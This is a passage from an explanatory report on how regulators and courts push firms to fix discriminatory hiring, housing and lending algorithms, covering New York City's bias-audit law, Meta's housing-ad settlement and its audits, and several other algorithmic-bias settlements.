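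The vendors also seem to have given up little by making the repair. Fixing the fault cut their overall error rates by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, and it spared them embarrassment in a market where customers could easily compare products. The French agencies didn't have to do much either, only answer some emails. An employer that would lose accuracy by repairing its screener has much more reason to resist, and we can't tell from the vendors' case or the referees' whether publicity would be enough to persuade it.

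Some vendors eventually withdrew their products. In June 2020, during protests over police violence, IBM gave up general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon suspended police use of its system, and Microsoft said it would not sell its own to American police without a national law. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire the feature that guesses a person's sex. By then the debate had moved from unequal error rates to whether companies should sell these tools at all, so the audits were at most one of several causes.

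### What a first reply leaves out

Most audit studies stop when the employer or landlord replies. Their fictitious applicants can't attend an interview, so the researchers never learn who would have got the job. Kline and colleagues warn that such studies can miss bias that appears only later in hiring. An employer could interview everyone and still turn down most of the Black candidates.

The New York experiment shows that a test of first contact can miss discrimination that happens later. Black testers got an appointment 36.1 percent of the time and white testers 34.8 percent, and Fang and colleagues found almost no sign of discrimination before the viewing. The gap against Hispanic testers appeared only in callbacks and offers after the viewing. The testers didn't notice it, and Hispanic testers did not report worse treatment than white testers did. Real applicants, who see only their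 own side of the process, would be even less likely to complain.

First replies still matter, because a person who never gets one can't rent the apartment. J-PAL's *Quantifying Racial Discrimination in Major US Housing Markets* describes an experiment that recorded both landlords' replies and who eventually moved in. When a landlord had not replied to a Black or Hispanic inquiry, the next tenant was 17.3 percent less likely to be Black or Hispanic. That is a correlation, but it suggests that a gap in replies usually reflects a real difference in who gets the home.

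Measuring only first replies is a bigger problem when a tester wants to change a firm than when it only wants to measure discrimination, because a firm that knows how it failed can fix that step and leave the rest alone. The employer in the earlier table, for example, patched only the cases testers would use. The French agencies that received a letter answered more emails, but the experiment didn't follow anyone to a viewing, so it can't show whether more North African tenants got flats.

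Tests of later stages take much more work. Software can submit thousands of job applications, while the New York experiment needed three trained people to visit each apartment and took 20 months to reach 653 landlords. An outsider testing a hiring algorithm usually sees only whether the applicant hears back, which depends on both the software and a recruiter. If the recruiter invites a few extra women to make up for a biased score, the replies can look fair even though the model is still biased.

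## Why do firms often change their paperwork and not their decisions?

Writing a policy, training recruiters or publishing a report costs an employer much less than changing how it picks people. Paper compliance means taking steps like these to signal obedience while making the same decisions as before. It can save the employer money if courts and regulators accept it. At p = 15 percent, the invented employer with the faulty screener expected to pay $12 million in penalties, so it made the $8 million repair. Suppose it could instead spend $200,000 on a policy and a training course, and these convinced enough judges to bring p down to 8 percent. Its expected penalties would fall to $6.4 million, for a total of $6.6 million. That is less than the cost of the repair, so it would leave the fault in place.

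### How policies became evidence

Congress outlawed employment discrimination in general terms in 1964 but never spelled out what employers had to do to comply, and executives didn't know either. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist and legal scholar, argued in *Working Law* (2016) that personnel managers and diversity consultants exaggerated the risk of lawsuits to sell executives on training, performance ratings, written promotion rules and internal grievance procedures. In her account, managers came to see these measures as obligatory as more firms adopted them.

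Judges then began to accept the measures as signs of fairness. *The Sorry State of Civil Rights*, Dobbin's review of the book, describes how this happened with grievance procedures. Defense lawyers kept citing the procedures in harassment cases. Judges first mentioned them in occasional decisions and later called them relevant. In two 1998 rulings, the Supreme Court made them part of a defense. Edelman calls this process legal endogeneity, because the firms that the law regulates end up shaping what the law means.

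The 1998 defense formally requires the employer to show that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the worker unreasonably failed to use the employer's grievance procedure. But Dobbin complains that judges can now ignore evidence of widespread harassment, look for a grievance procedure, "and check the box".

Many cases end before a judge writes an opinion. Edelman found that workers' lawyers advise them to drop a suit when the employer points to a diversity program, even a sham one. Large companies also settle cases that might set a precedent against them and fight those that might set a favorable one, so the case law gradually moves in their favor.

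In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court gave weight to a company's written policy. The women suing Wal-Mart said that it let local managers decide pay and promotion largely as they liked, and that the managers favored men. Women held about 70 percent of the hourly jobs in its stores and 33 percent of the management jobs. In explaining why some 1.5 million women could not sue together, the majority pointed out that Wal-Mart's announced policy forbade sex discrimination, though the policy showed very little about what store managers did. The majority's main objection was that thousands of managers had made separate decisions, with no common cause that a court could examine in one trial, and it would probably have ruled the same way without the policy.

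Dobbin finds Edelman's evidence overwhelming and criticizes only Congress and the courts. Dobbin concedes that symbolic measures "sometimes promote opportunity", but argues that firms keep them because they help them in court. The review goes too far in claiming that the law hardly deserves any credit for the progress women and minorities have made in lower-level jobs. Leonard and Miller both found that federal contractors increased their Black workforces more than other firms did, and Dobbin speaks well of the 1970s contractor program in the same review.

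Edelman's theory also fits some legal claims better than others. An anti-discrimination policy helps an employer most when the case depends on the employer's intent. It should help less in a disparate impact case, because training recruiters doesn't change how many women a screener passes. But the women suing Wal-Mart claimed both disparate impact and disparate treatment, and Wal-Mart's policy still counted against them when they tried to sue as a group.

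### Do the policies work?

Policies that firms adopt to please judges could still do some good. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly tested the most common ones in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), using reports from 708 private workplaces covering 1971 to 2002. Diversity training, and rating managers on diversity, did the least to raise the share of white women, Black women and Black men in management. Mentoring and networking programs did slightly more. Gains were broadest after employers made somebody responsible for the results, by appointing staff, setting up a committee or writing an affirmative action plan. Training and mentoring also worked better at employers that had done this.

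Employers chose their own programs, and those that set up committees may be more serious about change than those that hire trainers. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a manager can forget a training course more easily than ignore a colleague who checks the promotion figures every year and asks about them.

Since 2017, France has required companies with at least 300 employees to train their recruiters in non-discrimination at least once every five years. The training usually takes one day. Challe and colleagues tested two similar programs, which taught recruiters the law and a method for recruiting fairly. Before and after the training, they sent inquiries about job openings to 202 participating companies, using fictitious applicants with French and North African names. They also sent them to 606 untrained companies in the same industries and areas. The table shows how many percentage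 points more often the applicant with the French name got a positive reply.

| Companies | Gap before training | Gap about five months later |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 10.9 | 14.4 |
| Untrained | 13.7 | 8.1 |

The gap grew at the trained companies and shrank at the others, but neither change was statistically significant, nor was the difference between them. After adjusting for other factors, Challe and colleagues estimate that training widened the gap by 4 points, with a margin of error from 21 points wider to 13 points narrower. The untrained companies started with a gap of about 13 points, so the data are compatible with training having eliminated discrimination or made it much worse.

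The trained companies had also volunteered, and they were larger on average than the untrained ones. At about 40 percent of the trained companies, the messages went to a general address, so a colleague who had missed the course may have answered. The study gives no reason to think a day of training works, but it is only weak evidence that such training fails. The American results on training are more informative because they draw on three decades of workforce reports.

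### Hiding the applicant's name

Removing names from résumés can hurt minority candidates, even though it looks more promising than training because it changes what the recruiter can see. In Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon's *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (2015), the French public employment service randomly assigned firms that had agreed to take part to receive résumés either with or without names. The firms that received anonymous résumés became less likely to interview and hire minority candidates.

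Behaghel and colleagues explain this result by noting that firms were free to refuse, and the ones that agreed were not typical. If those firms were already giving minority candidates a fair or even generous reading, hiding the names stopped them from doing so.

The other reason is that a name can change how recruiters read a weak résumé. Suppose a candidate has been out of work for two years. A recruiter who sees a North African name may attribute part of the gap to discrimination by other employers and invite the candidate to an interview anyway. Without the name, the recruiter has no reason to make that allowance and counts the whole gap against the candidate.

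Random assignment makes this result credible for the firms that took part. The result doesn't show what would happen at firms that refused, and those may well be the ones where hiding names would help most. Similarly, an employer that deletes names before its software scores résumés can truthfully say the software never receives a name, but it has to count who passes to find out whether women or minority applicants are better off.

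### New York's bias audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for hiring or promotion unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. An independent auditor must calculate how the tool's results differ by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

If the tool selects people, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, as in the four-fifths rule. If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. In one of the city's own examples, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit". Twelve of the 16 Hispanic men score above the median, but only three of the 12 Asian women do, so the women's ratio is 0.33. Groups that small can differ a lot by chance,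 but the employer would have met its audit duty even if the groups had been large.

New York City's audit law doesn't require employers to take any particular action when an audit suggests that a tool has a disparate impact, though other discrimination laws still apply. The law also doesn't require the vendor that built the tool to get it audited. Both points come from *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers for employers from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the agency in charge of the law.

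An audit that counts scores above the median can also miss a gap in who gets interviewed. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the audit ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and those are 16 men and four women, women are selected at a quarter of the men's rate.

The employer has to post the results on its website, along with the number of applicants in each group, their rates and ratios, and the source of the data. It also has to tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The notice must explain how to ask for another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

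An employer that breaks these rules faces a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use without a valid audit is a separate violation. The city's lawyers can also ask a court to order the employer to comply, which means getting an audit and giving notice. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) puts the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year.

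That is less than an employer might lose by posting its audit. Suppose the invented employer's audit shows that women pass at 60 percent of the men's rate, and posting it would raise the yearly chance of a $20 million judgment from 5 to 15 percent. Posting would cost the employer an average of $2 million a year. Even if the city fined it the maximum every day, the employer would save money by not posting the audit.

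### The employer decides whether the law applies

Most employers don't need to take that risk, because they can decide that the law doesn't cover them. The city's rules apply only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law would cover an employer that bases its decisions 40 percent on a screening tool's score, 30 percent on experience and 30 percent on an interview. It would no longer apply if the employer kept the score at 40 percent but raised the interview to 45. Applicants have no way to check the weights an employer claims to use.

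In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits, spending up to half an hour on each site. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

The 95 percent figure doesn't measure how many employers broke the law, because some used no such tool, some had decided that theirs fell outside the rules, and others may have posted an audit where the students couldn't find it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and can't tell whether the employer had to post one. The sample also came mostly from firms that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or fast food.

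Of the 26 employers that replied to follow-up emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another firm used automated tools widely but, to comply, avoided using them for New York jobs, so applicants elsewhere got no benefit from the law.

In the audits that employers did post, only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools, perhaps most, would fall below that line, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two categories. It may have stopped using the tool, but it didn't answer when Wright and colleagues asked. This doesn't prove that employers hide bad results, but a lawyer could sensibly advise a client to risk the city's fine rather than give evidence to a plaintiff.

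### What the published audits can hide

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined a larger collection, with less flattering results. They gathered all the audits they could find up to November 2024, 116 in 44 reports. Two of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on civil rights. In 53 percent of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8.

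Each audit contains many ratios, which helps explain how this fits with only nine low ratios out of 386 in the earlier sample. The city's model audit has 23. If each ratio had a 2.3 percent chance of being low, as in that sample, and the ratios were independent, about 42 percent of such audits would contain at least one low ratio. Some low ratios would arise by chance in small groups, so 53 percent is not the share of tools that discriminate.

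The bigger problem is missing information. In 83 percent of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several cases this was true of most of them. The rules leave these people out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much difference they could make. If a of n known applicants in a group pass, and x applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between

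a/(n + x) and (a + x)/(n + x)

The lower figure assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to the group and failed, and the upper figure assumes that they all belong to it and passed. In the city's model audit, 170 of 390 Black applicants pass, and the ratio of their pass rate to that of white applicants is 0.84. Another 250 applicants are of unknown race or sex. If all of them were Black and had failed, the Black pass rate would be 170/640 and the ratio would be 0.51.

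Under that extreme assumption, 70 percent of the ratios Gerchick and colleagues examined could be below 0.8. If the applicants whose group is unknown have the same mix of groups as the others, the figure drops to 28 percent. The second assumption is more realistic, though people who decline to state their race may differ from those who state it.

Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose an employer's screener passes 25 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, a ratio of 0.5. If the auditor adds 9,900 women and 9,900 men from other firms, and half of each group passed, the pooled ratio is 0.995, which the employer can post. JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies seem to have posted results from the same underlying analyses of tools made by the hiring software company HireVue. A reader can't tell how much of the data came from any one of them.

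When there isn't enough real data, the rules let auditors use test data but set no standard for it. About 16 percent of the reports relied on test data. Some auditors had made up applicants' scores with a random number generator, which tends to give every group about the same result regardless of how the tool treats real people.

Vendors and auditors still made large claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but its public report left out how many applicants were in each group. One auditor passed tools even where it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool.

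### Waiting for complaints

The city relied largely on applicants to report violations, who had to know that an employer had used a tool, that the law covered it, and that an audit was missing. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the first two years of enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75 percent of the calls never reached the right agency, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

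The agency had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. The companies came from researchers' lists of employers with published audits, so an employer that had posted nothing was much less likely to be checked.

Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the agency no power to investigate on its own initiative. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the Comptroller said the agency had that power but rarely used it. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells the audits the law requires and gains if the city enforces it more strictly.) The agency answered that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, and promised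 clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking and closer reviews of the audits. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a way of finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all 17 possible violations.

Enforcement may increase under Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission and took over the agency in 2026. In a client alert, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement across the agency's work, backed by more money and staff. In *Local Law 25 of 2026*, the city also ordered a study of how automated tools affect employees. More inspectors would make a fine for a missing audit more likely, but an employer that had properly posted a ratio of 0.5 would have no new duty to fix its tool.

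### When paperwork helps

There is still a reasonable case for rules like these. An employer can't fix a gap it has never measured, and a city that later wants to require employers to fix gaps will need auditors, data and some agreement on what to calculate. Local Law 144 has created a market for auditors. It also let Gerchick and colleagues build a public dataset and show in detail where the calculations go wrong. Lawmakers elsewhere can use this work.

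The contractor program also relied on paperwork, and firms regularly missed their written goals. But an inspector could ask for their figures and act on them, and reviewed contractors did better than unreviewed ones. In Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly's study, firms that put someone in charge of diversity had an insider to do some of the inspector's work. The French warning letters also came from someone who had checked what each agency did.

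Paperwork can also make problems harder to notice. Edelman reviewed psychological research in which people became less likely to notice discrimination after an employer posted an equal opportunity notice or announced a diversity seminar. A "pass" on a bias audit could easily have the same effect on a manager who might otherwise have asked questions.

In New York, the agency that checks the audits refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights, which can act against a biased tool but doesn't collect the audits. An employer could therefore post a ratio of 0.5 every year, on time and in the right format, and satisfy the only agency responsible for checking it.

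## What have enforcers got firms to repair in deployed algorithms?

A few enforcers have gone further than New York City by getting companies to change software already in use. Some companies repaired the system and kept it, while others stopped using it on certain people or gave it up. The best-documented repair concerns housing advertisements on Facebook.

### From targeting to delivery

In 2016 ProPublica reported that Facebook let advertisers exclude users by race. A landlord could have used this to hide a vacancy from Black users without their knowing. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, sued Facebook (now Meta) and settled in March 2019. The company limited the targeting options for housing ads, and from December 2019 it published the ads in a library anyone could search.

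The 2019 settlement dealt mainly with the choices advertisers made. But Meta's own software also decides which eligible users see an ad, partly by predicting who will click on it. Researchers placed pairs of ads with the same neutral targeting and found that Meta still delivered them unevenly by race and sex (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*). Another audit found bias in Special Ad Audience, a tool that looked for people similar to an advertiser's existing customers.

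Separately, the Department of Housing and Urban Development had opened a case on its own initiative, much as an EEOC commissioner can. It investigated, charged Meta with discrimination and referred the case to the Justice Department, which sued on June 21, 2022. A court approved a settlement six days later, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*. Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to stop using Special Ad Audience for housing ads and to build a system that would narrow the gap between the users eligible to see a housing ad and those who saw it.

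Meta also paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act allowed. That amount is tiny for a company of Meta's size, so the fine alone can't explain why Meta rebuilt part of its ad software. The prospect of a long public lawsuit probably mattered more.

The settlement was due to expire at the end of 2022 unless the two sides agreed on numerical targets for the new system. They needed nine extra days, and the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) reported their agreement in a joint letter to the judge on January 9, 2023. The agreement extended the settlement to June 27, 2026. Setting the targets this late let both sides see what the system could do first, and it gave Meta a say in how demanding the targets would be.

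### How the system changes delivery

When a user opens one of Meta's apps, Meta runs an auction among the ads that target that user. Imana and colleagues give the formula for an ad's score:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click the ad. Advertisers generally set a budget, and Meta's software bids for them.

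Suppose the software bids $10 for an apartment ad with a quality score of 0.1. It predicts a 3 percent chance that a particular woman will click and a 2 percent chance that a particular man will. The ad scores 0.4 for her and 0.3 for him. If the best rival ad scores 0.35 for both, she sees the apartment ad and he doesn't. If the predictions differ this way for many users, the ad's audience will be mostly female, even though nobody aimed it at women.

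Meta's new system, the Variance Reduction System, multiplies the bid. A multiplier of 1.5 raises the ad's score for the man to 0.4, so he sees it too. A multiplier of 0.8 lowers its score for the woman to 0.34, so neither of them sees it. Both adjustments narrow the gap between men and women, but the second does it by showing the ad to fewer people.

While an ad runs, the system keeps measuring the makeup of the ad's audience, and a machine-learning model raises or lowers the bid for each user. The model receives a numerical summary of the user and the latest measurement of the gap, but not the user's race or sex, and predicts which adjustment will narrow the gap. To measure the audience, Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes.

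An employer that copied this method for a résumé screener could violate Title VII's ban on adjusting test scores. A court might find a violation even though the model never received race or sex directly.

### What a variance of 8 percent means

The settlement documents call the gap "variance", although it isn't the variance that statisticians use. The letter to the judge defines it as the earth mover's distance, a measure of how much of one distribution someone would have to move to turn it into another. Here it is the share of an ad's impressions that would have to go to a different group for the actual audience to match the eligible one. (An impression is one display of an ad to one user.)

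Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) confirms the formula. Guidehouse is a consulting firm that Meta proposed and paid, with the Justice Department's consent, to check its results. It takes the difference between each group's share of the eligible audience and its share of the actual impressions, ignores the signs, adds the differences up and halves the total. If the eligible audience is 50 percent women and 50 percent men, and the actual one is 58 percent women and 42 percent men, the variance is

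(|0.50 − 0.58| + |0.50 − 0.42|) / 2 = 0.08

or 8 percent. That meets the settlement's 10 percent threshold and misses its 5 percent one.

The eligible audience consists of users who fit the advertiser's targeting and have seen at least one ad on Meta in the past 30 days. People who see more ads count for more, though the documents differ on whether this means housing ads (Guidehouse) or ads of every kind (Imana and colleagues).

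This measure can miss the exclusion of a small group. Suppose 5 percent of an ad's eligible audience is Black, Meta shows the ad to no Black users, and white users get those impressions instead. The variance is (0.05 + 0.05) / 2, or 5 percent, so the ad meets even the stricter threshold. It would fail the four-fifths rule, because the ratio would be zero.

### Five reports from the reviewer

The settlement set targets for coverage, the percentage of housing ads with a variance at or below a threshold, but didn't require every ad to meet the thresholds. The targets rose in three steps during 2023 and then stayed the same.

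After its first report, Guidehouse published four more, in October 2023, March 2024, June 2024 and October 2024, and updated the last one in December 2024. The table covers ads with more than 1,000 impressions, which make up the vast majority of housing ads on Meta. Each cell shows the required coverage, then the coverage Meta achieved, in percent.

| Report date | Ads that ran in | Sex, variance within 10% | Sex, within 5% | Race, within 10% | Race, within 5% |
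|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 29, 2023 | Jan–Apr 2023 | 82.6 / 89.7 | 73.2 / 81.6 | 72.2 / 77.2 | 54.3 / 56.7 |
| October 30, 2023 | May–Aug 2023 | 87.2 / 94.5 | 79.1 / 89.1 | 76.1 / 81.0 | 57.5 / 61.6 |
| March 1, 2024 | Sep–Dec 2023 | 91.7 / 94.8 | 84.5 / 86.9 | 81.0 / 82.3 | 61.0 / 63.4 |
| June 28, 2024 | Jan–Apr 2024 | 91.7 / 95.5 | 84.5 / 87.5 | 81.0 / 82.9 | 61.0 / 64.3 |
| October 30, 2024 | May–Aug 2024 | 91.7 / 95.1 | 84.5 / 89.0 | 81.0 / 85.5 | 61.0 / 68.8 |

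Meta met every target, including a separate set for all ads with at least 300 impressions. It came closest to missing one in late 2023, when 81.3 percent of that larger group had a racial gap of 10 percent or less, against a target of 80.1 percent. Coverage by race kept rising in 2024, after the targets had stopped rising. Still, in the last period 31 percent of the ads in the table had a racial gap of more than 5 percent.

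The figures begin after Meta had switched the system on, so they can't show how much of the coverage the system caused. Guidehouse recalculated the coverage from totals that Meta supplied for each ad and matched Meta's figures every time, to a tenth of a point. This confirms Meta's arithmetic, but Guidehouse couldn't check the totals because it didn't have records of individual users.

Guidehouse tested the method on artificial data instead. Meta assigns people to a racial group if their surname and ZIP code make it at least 50 percent likely that they belong to it. When Guidehouse raised that cutoff to 60 percent, the share of artificial ads within the 10 percent threshold fell from 96.0 to 59.5 percent. Guidehouse accepted the 50 percent cutoff because lenders and regulators commonly use it. But the choice of cutoff, which few people would think to question, could evidently have decided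 whether Meta passed.

The reviews uncovered some mistakes. Meta estimates each eligible audience from a sample of up to 6,000 users. While following up Guidehouse's results, Meta discovered that about a quarter of the samples in late 2023 were smaller than requested, and it replaced the software in January 2024. The fourth report describes another error, in which Meta left out some ads that advertisers had labeled as both housing and something else. Guidehouse calculated that Meta would have met the targets without either error.

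This was a much tougher check than New York's bias audits. Meta had to meet a numerical target every four months, not just publish a number. The Justice Department also received the reports, and the judge could settle disputes over what information Meta had to hand over.

### A test with $20 ads

Imana and colleagues tested the system without Meta's help. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads, spending $20 on each ad over 24 hours. In each pair they labeled one ad as housing, which switches the system on, and left the other unlabeled. Meta requires advertisers to label real housing ads, so all the ads were for other things, including a hair product, golf and two universities. The audiences came from North Carolina's public voter file, which records race and sex, and each had equal numbers of Black and white people and of men and women.

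Half of the pairs were used to measure variance by race. Without the system, all 18 of these ads had a variance above 10 percent. With it, all 18 were below 10 percent and 15 were below 5 percent. The system made less difference to the variance by sex, which was already under 5 percent for most ads.

Imana and colleagues couldn't see the makeup of the eligible audience as Meta calculates it, so they estimated it by averaging the audiences of the ads that ran with the system on. Those ads were bound to be fairly close to their own average, so the variances may be too low. But the audiences did change a great deal. Black users received about 60 to 65 percent of the hair product ad's impressions without the system and 43 to 44 percent with it.

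In 2023 Meta said it would extend the system to job and credit ads, which the settlement didn't cover. Imana and colleagues reran the hair product ad with job and credit labels, and 55 to 60 percent of the impressions went to Black users. This was closer to the result without the system than to the result for housing, and the variance stayed above 10 percent.

That comparison used only one ad, run on three audiences, so it can't show how Meta treats job ads in general. Still, the gap appeared even though Meta already had software that could close it. The obvious difference is that Meta had court-ordered targets for housing ads but not for the others. If this holds for real job ads, a company may need an enforceable target before it will use a repair it has already developed.

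### Who paid for the repair?

Ads with the system on reached 9.8 percent fewer people on average, and reaching a thousand people cost 12 percent more. The ads in each pair had to use separate audiences so that they wouldn't compete with each other, and differences in outside competition may have affected some of the results. The figures also come from small one-day campaigns, and the system takes a few hours to start working, so the effect on longer campaigns could differ.

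In six comparisons that used the hair product ad, Imana and colleagues counted how many people in each group saw it. In four, fewer people in each group saw the ad when the system was on, which they call leveling down. The settlement allowed this because it required the audience to have the right proportions but did not stop Meta from shrinking it.

Meta seems to have borne only part of the burden of the repair. It paid its engineers, but advertisers faced higher prices and users saw fewer housing ads. A company is more willing to make a repair when it can pass on some of the burden, but some of that burden may then fall on the people the repair should help.

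Much of that loss may have been avoidable. In another 36 comparisons, Imana and colleagues split the $20 into four $5 campaigns for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In the vast majority, the split campaigns reached more people in each group, at a lower cost per person, than a single campaign with Meta's system on.

They suggest that Meta could split budgets for advertisers. That would be difficult because Meta would have to sort individual users by estimated race, which its present model avoids. It also couldn't leave the split to landlords, since the settlement bars it from offering them targeting options related to race or sex. But the experiment shows that an audience can be made more balanced without making it smaller.

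The settlement's targets have other gaps. They count impressions, not people, so an ad that Meta shows once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. They also give every ad the same weight, however many people see it. Imana and colleagues estimated the possible effect of this using about 33,000 political ads, for which Meta publishes data. If Meta had left the largest 19 percent of those ads uncorrected, as the target for race would allow, 79 percent of all impressions would have escaped correction.

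There is no evidence that Meta did this with housing ads. In Guidehouse's reports, coverage was higher for ads with more than 1,000 impressions than for a broader group that included smaller ads, which suggests that Meta wasn't neglecting the bigger ones. But the reports don't separate out the very largest campaigns. A regulator writing new targets could easily weight ads by the number of people they reach.

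### After the order ended

It is unclear whether the reviews continued after January 2025. The Justice Department's page on the case, last updated on January 21 of that year, lists five reports. *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Compliance With Settlement Agreement To Address Discrimination* (2025), a page kept by the department's New York prosecutors, dates from three days later. The settlement called for a report for each four-month period, or about ten by the time it ended. Guidehouse may have kept writing reports that nobody posted, so the lack of updates doesn't show that Meta stopped complying.

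It is also unclear what happened after the term ended on June 27, 2026. Meta had promised to meet the targets only until then, so unless the court extended the order, Meta could have weakened the system or turned it off. There is reason to worry that it did, because the supermarkets discussed earlier stopped promoting women once their lawsuits were over. The contractors that kept their gains after their government contracts ended are a more hopeful precedent, but they may have found that better hiring paid for itself. Meta has less reason to keep its system, which raises advertisers' costs.

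Someone could find out fairly cheaply, because the 72 ads in the first experiment cost at most $1,440. Imana and colleagues designed the method to need only an ordinary advertising account.

### Payments, restrictions and bans

*Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) collects 15 American legal actions over algorithmic bias. Its table lists seven as settled by May 2025, although its text describes one of them, against Navy Federal Credit Union, as ongoing. Most of the others were pending. One investigation, into the Apple Card, used regression analysis of lending decisions and found no unlawful discrimination. The list is incomplete because many settlements and agency files never become public.

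The table below compares Meta's case with what is known of four other settled cases from that list, and adds two companies that are not on it.

| Company | What it did | Type of change | Published test afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2022 | Built a new delivery system for housing ads | Repair | Yes, by Guidehouse and by Imana and colleagues |
| Allstate, 2007 | Agreed to a new pricing algorithm | Repair, if it worked | None reported |
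| Earnest, 2025 | Changed its underwriting | Repair, if it worked | Unclear |
| iTutorGroup, 2023 | Paid $365,000 and changed its policies | Payment and policies | None reported |
| SafeRent, 2024 | Paid $2.28 million and changed how it screens voucher holders | Restriction | None reported |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Accepted a five-year ban on facial recognition | Withdrawal | None reported |
| HireVue, 2021 | Dropped facial analysis from video interviews | Withdrawal of one feature | Only of its later tools |

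"None reported" means that Chien and colleagues describe the outcome but mention no later test. Somebody may have run one privately.

Allstate, an insurer, agreed to replace its pricing algorithm 15 years before Meta's settlement. Policyholders had accused the company of using credit scores in a way that overcharged minority customers, which Allstate denied. The settlement documents don't describe how Allstate developed the new algorithm. The company kept no record of its customers' race, so it couldn't identify the people entitled to notice of the settlement. Anyone checking the new prices for bias would have had to estimate race first, as Meta does.

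Earnest, a student lender, changed its underwriting under a settlement with the Massachusetts attorney general. An underwriting model is hard to test from outside because a tester would need realistic credit histories, not just a name and an address. Upstart, another online lender, let an outside monitor examine its model.

The iTutorGroup case was much simpler. The EEOC alleged that the tutoring company's software automatically rejected women over 55 and men over 60. Deleting a rule like that costs almost nothing, so even a modest penalty should be enough to make a firm do it. A tester could easily check whether the rule was gone by sending two applications that differ only in the date of birth, while posted policies and training would not show this.

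SafeRent sells scores that landlords use to choose tenants. Rental applicants in Massachusetts said SafeRent treated people with housing vouchers unfairly by relying on their credit histories, even though a voucher guarantees the landlord's rent. Black and Hispanic applicants are more likely to have both vouchers and poor credit. The Verge reported that SafeRent would stop scoring low-income tenants under a settlement.

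This kind of restriction can be sensible when a score is unreliable for one identifiable group. But a Black applicant with a poor credit history and no voucher would still get a low score. Landlords also have to judge voucher holders some other way, and may turn them down. To find out whether the settlement helped, someone would have to compare how many voucher holders got apartments before and after it. Testing the software alone can't show this.

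Rite Aid used facial recognition in its pharmacies to spot suspected shoplifters. It matched customers against low-quality photographs, and one photograph set off more than 900 alerts in five days. False matches were especially likely for women and for Black, Latino and Asian customers. The Federal Trade Commission banned the company from using the technology for five years. A ban is easier to enforce than a repair because an inspector only has to check whether the system is running, not measure its errors. But a ban also removes any benefits of the system, and store guards may still follow the same customers.

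HireVue changed its product without being ordered to. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the company's software, which analyzed job applicants' faces in recorded interviews. HireVue dropped the facial analysis in 2021 but continued to score what applicants said. Employers in New York later posted pooled audits, but these cover HireVue's newer tools and don't compare them with the old version, so they can't show whether dropping the feature made hiring fairer.

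Only one settled case on Chien and colleagues' list, iTutorGroup's, was about hiring, and the alleged fault was a fixed age limit. *Mobley v. Workday*, which was still pending in May 2025, concerns software much closer to the résumé screener in the earlier examples.

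## How can anyone show that a better system was available at a reasonable cost?

Meta and the other firms that settled agreed to change their systems, so no judge had to decide whether a better system was available. If the hypothetical employer refuses to change its screener, a woman it rejected has to prove in court that a better one was available. As in the warehouse example, once she has shown the gap and the employer has shown that the screener is necessary, she can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt.

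If the alternative is cheap and works just as well, the employer has little reason to refuse it. The hard cases are those where the alternative would be less accurate, cost more or take longer, and the law is vague about how large a drawback an employer has to accept.

### What courts have said about cost

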